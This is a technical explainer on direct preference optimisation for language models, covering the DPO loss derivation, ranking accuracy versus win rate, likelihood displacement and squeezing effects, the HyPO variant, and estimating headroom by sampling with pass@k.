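# Which Training Examples Drive Preference Optimisation, and How to Estimate Headroom Before Training

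## How preference optimisation works and what counts as a gain

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, mostly for qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as helpfulness or the quality of a summary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method, DPO, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Several open models from 2025, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained with DPO on written-out reasoning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, since large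 laboratories have the resources for methods that can achieve better results.

### Sampling, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the model emits an end marker. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, so a model has a success rate on a prompt rather than a single result. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities, and a value around −50 would be ordinary for an answer of a hundred tokens.

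Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of answers that someone has written or selected as good examples. The fine-tuned model is usually the starting point for preference optimisation. The examples show the model what to write, but not which of two plausible answers is worse.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the public dataset used in many of the experiments in later sections. It has 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because the answers come from a fixed pool, most of the pairs are off-policy for a new model, meaning that the model being trained did not write the answers.

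To turn comparisons into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

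If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. Giving each response a score on a single scale is a simplification, because such scores cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences between texts need not be transitive.

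A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that outputs such a score. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over a set of pairs. The external reward gap is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives to the two answers in a pair.

### Deriving the DPO loss

With a reward model in hand, the older procedure used reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ (the model in training, seen as a distribution over answers) that earns high reward without drifting far from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt it maximises

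$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the reward model scores accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The parameter beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty.

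This problem has an exact solution. Putting the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is the reference model reweighted: each answer's old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled. Suppose only two answers exist, the reference model gives the better one with probability 0.2, its reward is 1 and the other's is 0. With beta at 0.5 the better answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, and its probability rises to 0.65. With beta at 1 it rises only to 0.40.

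Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of an answer. The second is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the implicit margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Replacing the unknown optimum by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

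$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus the reference model's, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the implicit margin.

Training needs only four log-probabilities per pair, with no separate reward model or sampling. The two log-probabilities from the reference model never change. The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the implicit rewards rank the rejected answer higher.

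### One pair in numbers

Take a pair for which the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −45. It is, in other words, far more likely to write the worse one. Let beta be 0.1. Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so the implicit margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. After some training the figures might stand like this:

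| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −49 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Rejected | −45 | −47 | −2 | −0.2 |

The implicit margin is now 0.3 and the loss has dropped to 0.554, but the policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one ($e^{2}\approx 7.4$). Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the loss must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ before the order flips, where $c$ is the reference model's log-probability advantage for the rejected answer. Here $c$ is 5 and the threshold is 0.474.

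The ideal shift in the log-probability gap between the two answers depends on beta and on the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. If three raters in four would prefer it, the ideal implicit margin is $\log 3 = 1.10$. At a beta of 0.1, that means a shift of 11, which would turn a deficit of 5 into a lead of 6. At a beta of 1, the ideal shift is only 1.1, so even a perfectly trained policy that started with a deficit of 5 would still give the worse answer a higher probability.

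### Three things called a gain

Papers on preference optimisation report three kinds of improvement: the model ranks held-out pairs correctly more often, writes answers that a judge prefers, or solves more tasks. A method can improve one of these without improving the others.

Ranking can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. Ranking accuracy, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The pair in the table counts as a success under the first measure but a failure under the second. Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% on most common preference datasets, for models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. In a training run on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than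 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Answer length explains some of the low scores, since longer texts have lower probabilities and chosen answers tend to be longer. The models are also old, but the threshold on the loss is a theorem, so it holds for newer models too.

Ranking concerns answers that already exist. Win rate concerns what the model writes: it is the share of prompts on which a judge, nowadays usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a comparison model's. Two benchmarks recur in the literature:

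- AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a regression that estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long.
- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and has a judge compare each answer with one from an early GPT-4.

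The length correction makes a model's win rate depend much less on how verbose it is asked to be. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

A lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training and then diverged, with win rate falling as the policy moved away from the reference model. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a small constructed example in which the model with the lower DPO loss (0.51 against 0.78) also has the lower win rate over the starting model (0.54 against 0.67).

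A judge's preference also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, its Arena-Hard score fell by only 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The main argument for trusting both benchmarks is that they order models much as Chatbot Arena voters do. Across eight leading models of the time, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two test suites that have known answers.

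Task accuracy closes that gap where an answer can be checked. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a solution on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500 as correct if its final number matches the reference answer. Many papers use such tests to check whether training has damaged general abilities. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, runs task benchmarks for this purpose and reports win rates as its main result.

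The most thorough comparison of these measures is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models of five sizes under many combinations of learning rate and beta, then scored every run on four judge-based chat benchmarks and seven task benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, DPO added 176 Elo points over the fine-tuned starting model, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons, though the worst settings made the model worse. Low loss on held-out pairs was almost useless for picking good runs, because its rank correlation with final performance was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for tasks. The DPO loss depends on beta, so it is not strictly comparable between runs with different betas, but the relation was also erratic among runs that shared a beta. Chat and task results also diverged, and at 4 billion parameters the best learning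 rate for tasks was five times the best one for chat. Some of this divergence is to be expected because the task suite covers very different abilities.

In tool-using agents, too, a large margin was a poor guide to the best checkpoint. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated 16 DPO configurations on tasks in settings such as airlines, retail and banking, and the banking score collapsed to 0.01 in one configuration. The margin can grow even while the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. A positive implicit reward for the chosen answer was a better indicator.

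### Room to improve, and the pairs that would use it

Anyone planning a training run has to ask whether the starting model has room to improve and which pairs would produce that improvement. Headroom is the difference between the best score a given kind of training could reach and the starting model's score. A headroom estimate has to refer to one of the three gains, since a model may have plenty of headroom on AlpacaEval 2 and hardly any on GSM8K.

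The questions are linked because a pair can teach only a difference that the model has not yet learned and is able to learn. The reweighting formula makes this concrete. Return to the prompt with two possible answers, a reward difference of 1 and a beta of 0.5, and vary how often the reference model gives the better answer:

| Probability of the better answer before | At the optimum | Gain |
|---|---|---|
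| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

A model that already gives the better answer 99 times in 100 has almost nothing to gain from the pair. A model that almost never gives it also gains little, because the optimum can only multiply the probability the model already assigns to that answer. The first limit is firm, but the second depends on beta. At a beta of 0.1, the same formula would raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.96, although the rankings that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that real training runs stop far short of their theoretical optimum. The calculation covers only two answers, so it also leaves out how a real model generalises from one prompt to others.

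*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) notes that little is known about which properties of preference data improve reasoning. In its experiments, performance on unfamiliar reasoning tasks rose steadily as the gap in capability widened between the model that wrote the chosen answers and the one that wrote the rejected answers. Selecting pairs by how much the two answers differed in judged quality made training more data-efficient.

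The DPO loss can't be used to select pairs before training. Before the first update, every implicit margin is zero, so every pair has the same loss of 0.693, whether the model has already learned the difference between the two responses or has no chance of learning it. Telling these pairs apart requires other measurements, starting with the starting model's own responses to the prompts.

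## What a single preference pair does to the model

Every pair has the same loss before the first DPO update, but the pairs do not all change the model in the same way. The change depends on the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters $\theta$ grows. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. With $m$ for the implicit margin, that direction is

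$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model's log-probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, though they still affect $m$. This leaves a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, and a difference between two gradients. The first points towards parameters that make the chosen answer more probable, and the second does the same for the rejected answer.

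### Weight and information

At the first step $m$ is zero for every pair, so every weight is 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its derivation. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) selects pairs by the gap in quality between the two answers, as scored by a rubric, and points out that this gap does not by itself change the initial weight. Pairs already differ in the second factor, however. If two answers share most of their text, their gradients largely cancel, while two unrelated answers leave a large difference. Influence functions, which estimate a pair's effect on held-out loss, use this factor.

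Once training is under way, the weight falls steadily as the margin grows. It does not peak at zero. The quantity that peaks there is the information in a label, $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$:

| Implicit margin | Weight | Label information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 |

Label information measures how much a trainer can expect to learn from an unseen label. Suppose the policy's margin is accurate, so that a rater prefers the first answer with probability $p=\sigma(m)$. The weight is $1-p$ if the rater prefers the first answer and $p$ otherwise. The average squared weight is therefore $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the Fisher information about the margin. It is highest at $p=1/2$, when the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer.

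A margin near zero is therefore a reason to label a pair, but not a reason to expect DPO to learn most from it, because a pair that the policy confidently ranks the wrong way gets a larger weight. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the weight as concentrating learning "near the decision boundary". The formula does not support that reading, though it can still be a fair description of a real training run. All margins start at zero and most of them rise, so few pairs ever reach a strongly negative margin, and the ones still near zero have most of the remaining weight. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) proved a version of this, in which the hard pairs come to dominate the gradient as other pairs acquire large margins. This can even undo earlier progress, since the margin of an easy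 pair shrinks when its gradient points against the gradients of the hard pairs.

Other losses distribute the weight differently. IPO, a variant with a squared-error loss, has a weight that falls linearly as the margin grows, reaches zero at a target margin and turns negative beyond it. KTO, which can learn from answers marked good or bad without pairing them, has a bell-shaped weight that peaks near zero.

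Under DPO the weight never reaches zero, so with clean labels the margin $m$ grows without limit, though only logarithmically. Wrong labels limit the margin. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the average push on the margin is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)$, which simplifies to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. This reaches zero at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.9 when 5% of labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues observed the change from unbounded to bounded margins in their training runs.

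### Three different boundaries

A boundary pair is one whose margin is near zero, and papers use at least three margins:

- The implicit margin is zero when the policy separates the two answers exactly as much as the reference model does.
- The external reward gap is zero when a separate reward model gives both answers the same score.
- The log-probability gap, the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, is zero when the policy is equally likely to write either.

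These can point in different directions for the same pair. Here are two invented pairs, with beta at 0.1:

| Pair | External reward gap | Log-probability gap | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before training | 4.0 | −20 | 0 |
| A, later | 4.0 | −5 | 1.5 |
| B, before training | 0.1 | +12 | 0 |
| B, later | 0.1 | +8 | −0.4 |

A is an easy pair and B is on the boundary throughout, according to the external gap. Both start on the boundary according to the implicit margin, but A later looks learned and B looks wrong. Yet the policy still assigns a higher probability to the worse answer in A and to the better answer in B. The implicit margin and the log-probability gap cross zero together only if the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability.

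Selecting pairs with small margins can therefore produce quite different data depending on which margin is used. Selecting by the implicit margin also requires a model that has already had some preference training.

### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

In pair A the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Training has to shift the log-probability gap by 20 nats towards the preferred answer before the model is equally likely to write either one. At a beta of 0.1, that shift is an implicit margin of 2. By then the loss has fallen by more than four fifths, from 0.693 to 0.127, and the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12.

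The shrinking weight also makes large errors disproportionately slow to correct. Xu and colleagues solved the equation of motion exactly for a single pair trained in isolation and found that $m+e^{m}$ grows in proportion to training time. With beta at 0.1, removing a deficit of 5 nats takes 115 of their units of training time, a deficit of 20 takes 839, and a deficit of 50 takes about 15,240, so a tenfold larger deficit needs more than 130 times the training. In a real run, other pairs also move the margin up or down, so these figures describe only a tendency.

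In 2024 Chen and colleagues, who had measured ranking accuracies below 60% on most datasets, asked how well a model would rank its pairs if training reached the optimum. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then at the optimum

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

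The optimum ranks a pair correctly when this ratio exceeds 1. For a deficit of $c$ nats, that requires $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ to exceed $\beta c$. Pair A needs 88% of raters on its side at a beta of 0.1, but only 55% at a beta of 0.01. The share of pairs that pass the test is the idealised ranking accuracy, and its distance from the measured accuracy is the alignment gap. Chen and colleagues computed both on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with rated answers, and took the median over a range of betas:

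| Model | Measured | Idealised | Measured, per token | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The per-token columns divide each log-probability by the answer's length, which removes the penalty on long answers. The alignment gap runs from 19 to 59 percentage points, so most of the shortfall comes from training that stops far short of the optimum rather than from the optimum itself. The idealised figures are probably too high. Where the raters were unanimous, the formula gives an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues substituted a share just below 1, but agreement among a few raters is weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree.

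Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the chosen answers alone before preference optimisation, but ranking accuracy hardly rose. This is unsurprising, since the models had learned nothing about which answers were worse. The pairs that were hardest to flip had much longer answers and generally more ambiguous labels than the easy ones.

### A remedy for pairs the reference model gets wrong

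These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but the pattern has persisted. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO ranked only 55.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. The paper calls a pair pessimistic when the reference model favours the rejected answer, and uses the term "premature satisfaction" for the way the weight on such a pair fades. In its example, beta is 1, the reference model's log-probability gap is −3 and the policy's has improved to −1. The implicit margin is therefore 2, and the weight has already fallen to 0.12 although the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

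One solution is to drop the reference model and train directly on the log-probability gap, as SimPO does with length-normalised probabilities. This keeps the weight high until the ranking is right, but the reference model no longer holds the policy near its starting point. Using a better reference model helps only partly. Even with a reference already trained with SimPO, about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs were pessimistic.

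The proposed remedy, HyPO, changes one term. Where DPO subtracts the reference model's gap $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from the policy's gap $\Delta_\theta$, HyPO subtracts $\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big)$$

HyPO behaves like DPO when the reference model ranks the pair correctly. When the reference model ranks it wrongly, HyPO treats that model as having no preference between the two answers. The quantity in the sigmoid then crosses zero where the policy becomes equally likely to write either answer, so two of the three boundaries coincide. Pair A would start with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.50, so weights differ between pairs from the first step. At the flip, its weight would be 0.50, compared with 0.12 under DPO.

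With the same starting model, data and settings, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that comes from a stronger recipe that adds a reference model already trained with SimPO and a fixed extra margin of 10. In an ablation on two Llama 3 models, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for roughly half of the 8.9-point lead.

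HyPO assumes that the label is right and the reference model is wrong. When the label is wrong, DPO's fading weight limits the damage, and HyPO removes that protection, as the paper acknowledges. A pair can also count as pessimistic simply because the better answer is longer. HyPO then keeps training the model until it is more likely to produce that exact long text than the shorter one, which is a stricter requirement than preferring good answers.

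### When both answers lose probability

HyPO and DPO both depend only on the difference between two log-probabilities. In the first section's worked pair, the chosen answer gained 1 nat and the rejected answer lost 2, for a margin of 0.3. The margin would be the same if the chosen answer had lost 2 and the rejected one 5. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for training in which the loss falls but the chosen answers become less probable. This is separate from the ranking problem, since a model can rank a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either answer. Papers from 2026 still treat it as a serious weakness. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), for example, cites eleven papers that report it.

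The gradient shows when it happens. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derived equations for how both log-probabilities move under a broad family of losses. For DPO, which weights the two answers equally, a small step changes them in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \|s_w\|^2 - \langle s_w,s_l\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \langle s_w,s_l\rangle - \|s_l\|^2$$

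Here $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The first term for the chosen answer is the increase from its own gradient. The second term reduces that increase, because the parameters that make the rejected answer less likely also produce the chosen one. Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is 1.2, so the chosen answer changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8. The margin still grows by 2.6, so the loss curve doesn't show that the chosen answer became less likely.

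Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

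A model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next word by the inner product of that vector with the word's own. Training on a pair moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that words sit on a single line from agreement to refusal, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the update direction is 2 − 3 = −1. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, which widens the gap between them as intended. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 2, because the text vector has moved towards agreement.

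For longer answers Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal text vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w,H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen answer, but uses internal vectors instead of gradients. It needs only one forward pass over the data, so a trainer can compute it before training. To test it, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five points in the CHES ranking. Chosen answers gained probability at low scores but lost it at higher ones, with larger losses as the score rose. Neither the number of edits between the two answers nor the similarity of their final internal vectors predicted this. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer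 was often longer than the chosen one, which fits the gradient condition because longer answers usually have larger gradients.

### When displacement does harm

Displacement can be harmless. At the optimum derived in the first section, an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average over everything the reference model might write. A chosen answer that is merely the less bad of two should therefore lose probability to better ones. But a pair contains no information about those better answers, so nothing in the loss directs the probability towards them.

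Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each unsafe request in a set, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The initial models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of pairs, and learning to prefer one refusal to another made refusals in general less likely. All of the pairs were on-policy, which shows that sampling from the model being trained does not prevent this problem when the two answers are alike.

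Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. Discarding so much data is practical for a narrow safety set but much less so for a general one, where Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign.

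A further mechanism sends probability to whatever the model already favours. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called it the squeezing effect. A model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The likeliest token gets the biggest boost. One step of size 1 on the scores against a token with a probability of 0.01 gives:

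| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The rejected token had almost no probability to lose, so most of the probability gained by the leading token came from tokens other than these two. If one of those other tokens belongs to a good answer, that answer becomes less likely too.

Ren and Sutherland tracked how the probabilities of different answers changed during DPO in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models. Among the sequences they followed, only the one built from the model's most likely token at each position became more probable, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. All the others became less probable, including paraphrases of the chosen answer. The sequence that rose isn't necessarily a good answer, and its rise may explain why models trained too long with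 DPO repeat themselves.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one effect, but the single-word experiments suggest two mechanisms with the same result. When both answers are single words, training raises the chosen word's score and lowers the rejected word's score after the same text, so the changes to the other words' scores cancel. Squeezing therefore requires answers that continue after they diverge, whereas the geometry of word vectors can cause displacement in a single token.

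Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is typical of off-policy pairs. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, found the same in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. The probability of the chosen answers first rose, then fell as that of the rejected answers approached zero, and answers outside the training pairs gained the lost probability. The effect was mildest when chosen and rejected answers both started at a probability of 0.12, as on-policy answers might, rather than 0.02.

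This suggests making the rejected answers more probable before DPO lowers their probability. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both answers of each pair, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, its answers were slightly worse than those of a model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers, with a win rate of 47%. After four epochs of DPO on both models, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

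Chen, Wu and colleagues instead rebalance the two gradients during training. For the chosen answer to hold steady or rise while the rejected one falls, the ratio of the chosen answer's weight to the rejected answer's must lie between $\rho\,\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$ and $\|s_l\|/(\rho\,\|s_w\|)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients. In the example above, that range is 1.2 to 3.3, whereas DPO's ratio is always 1. Their method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights towards a ratio of $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, which is 2 here. The chosen answer then gains 0.57 and the rejected one loses 1.13. This protection makes the margin grow more slowly, by 1.7 instead of 2.6.

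Calibration helped more when the uncalibrated run had gone badly. With Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six task benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated run had clearly failed, scoring 22.7% on multiple-choice science questions, and several other loss functions reached about 36 without calibration. With Qwen2.5 7B, where ordinary DPO had trained normally, the average rose from 44.8 to 45.3, too little to distinguish from sampling error.

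## Estimating headroom by sampling the starting model

A trainer can estimate how much a model has to gain before running a single DPO update. The estimate requires the starting model, a set of prompts and a grader, which can be anything that scores an answer: an answer key, a unit test, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the grader and the sampling settings, including the length limit and the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are.
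2. Draw $N$ answers to each prompt from the starting model.
3. Grade every answer and record each prompt's success rate $p$, or its mean score if the grades are not simply right or wrong.
4. Compare the average answer with the best one, prompt by prompt and then over the whole set.

Sixteen answers per prompt are enough for a first look. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that improve by grading their own answers, used 128. The prompts should resemble the ones the trainer will later use to measure the gain.

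### Why sampling gives only a lower bound

Headroom depends on the best score training could reach, which nobody can observe. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automatic prompt rewriting in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, noting that an improvement proves only that the headroom is at least that large.

If one of 16 sampled answers to a prompt is correct, training could make the model solve it more often. A prompt with no correct answers may still have headroom, because a seventeenth answer might be correct or training on other prompts might teach the missing step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to prove theorems by reinforcement learning, with a proof checker as the grader. Given 32 attempts per theorem, the starting model proved 7,707 of 9,600. The best training variant proved 8,065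 with the same number of attempts, although each theorem was new to the model when it came up. The starting model might have proved some of the extra theorems with more attempts, but its score at 32 attempts was clearly not the limit of what training could achieve.

Even the lower bound depends on reliable grades, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate that if an optimiser tries $k$ candidates on $n$ tasks and none is better than the baseline, the top scorer will still appear better by about $\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score differences across tasks. One of their optimisers tried 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems and found an apparent gain of 6.0 points, but the gain on fresh problems was 0.4 points. In a simulation with no real improvement, the median apparent gain was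 6.2 points.

### Estimating pass@k

For right-or-wrong grades, the usual measure of the best answer is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With a known success rate it would be $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice a trainer has $n$ samples, $c$ of them correct, and uses the estimator from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

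The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers picked without replacement from the $n$ are all wrong. With 16 samples and 2 correct, pass@1 is $2/16 = 0.125$. For pass@8, there are 12,870 ways to pick 8 answers from 16 and 3,003 ways to pick 8 from the 14 wrong ones, so the estimate is $1 - 3003/12870 = 0.77$.

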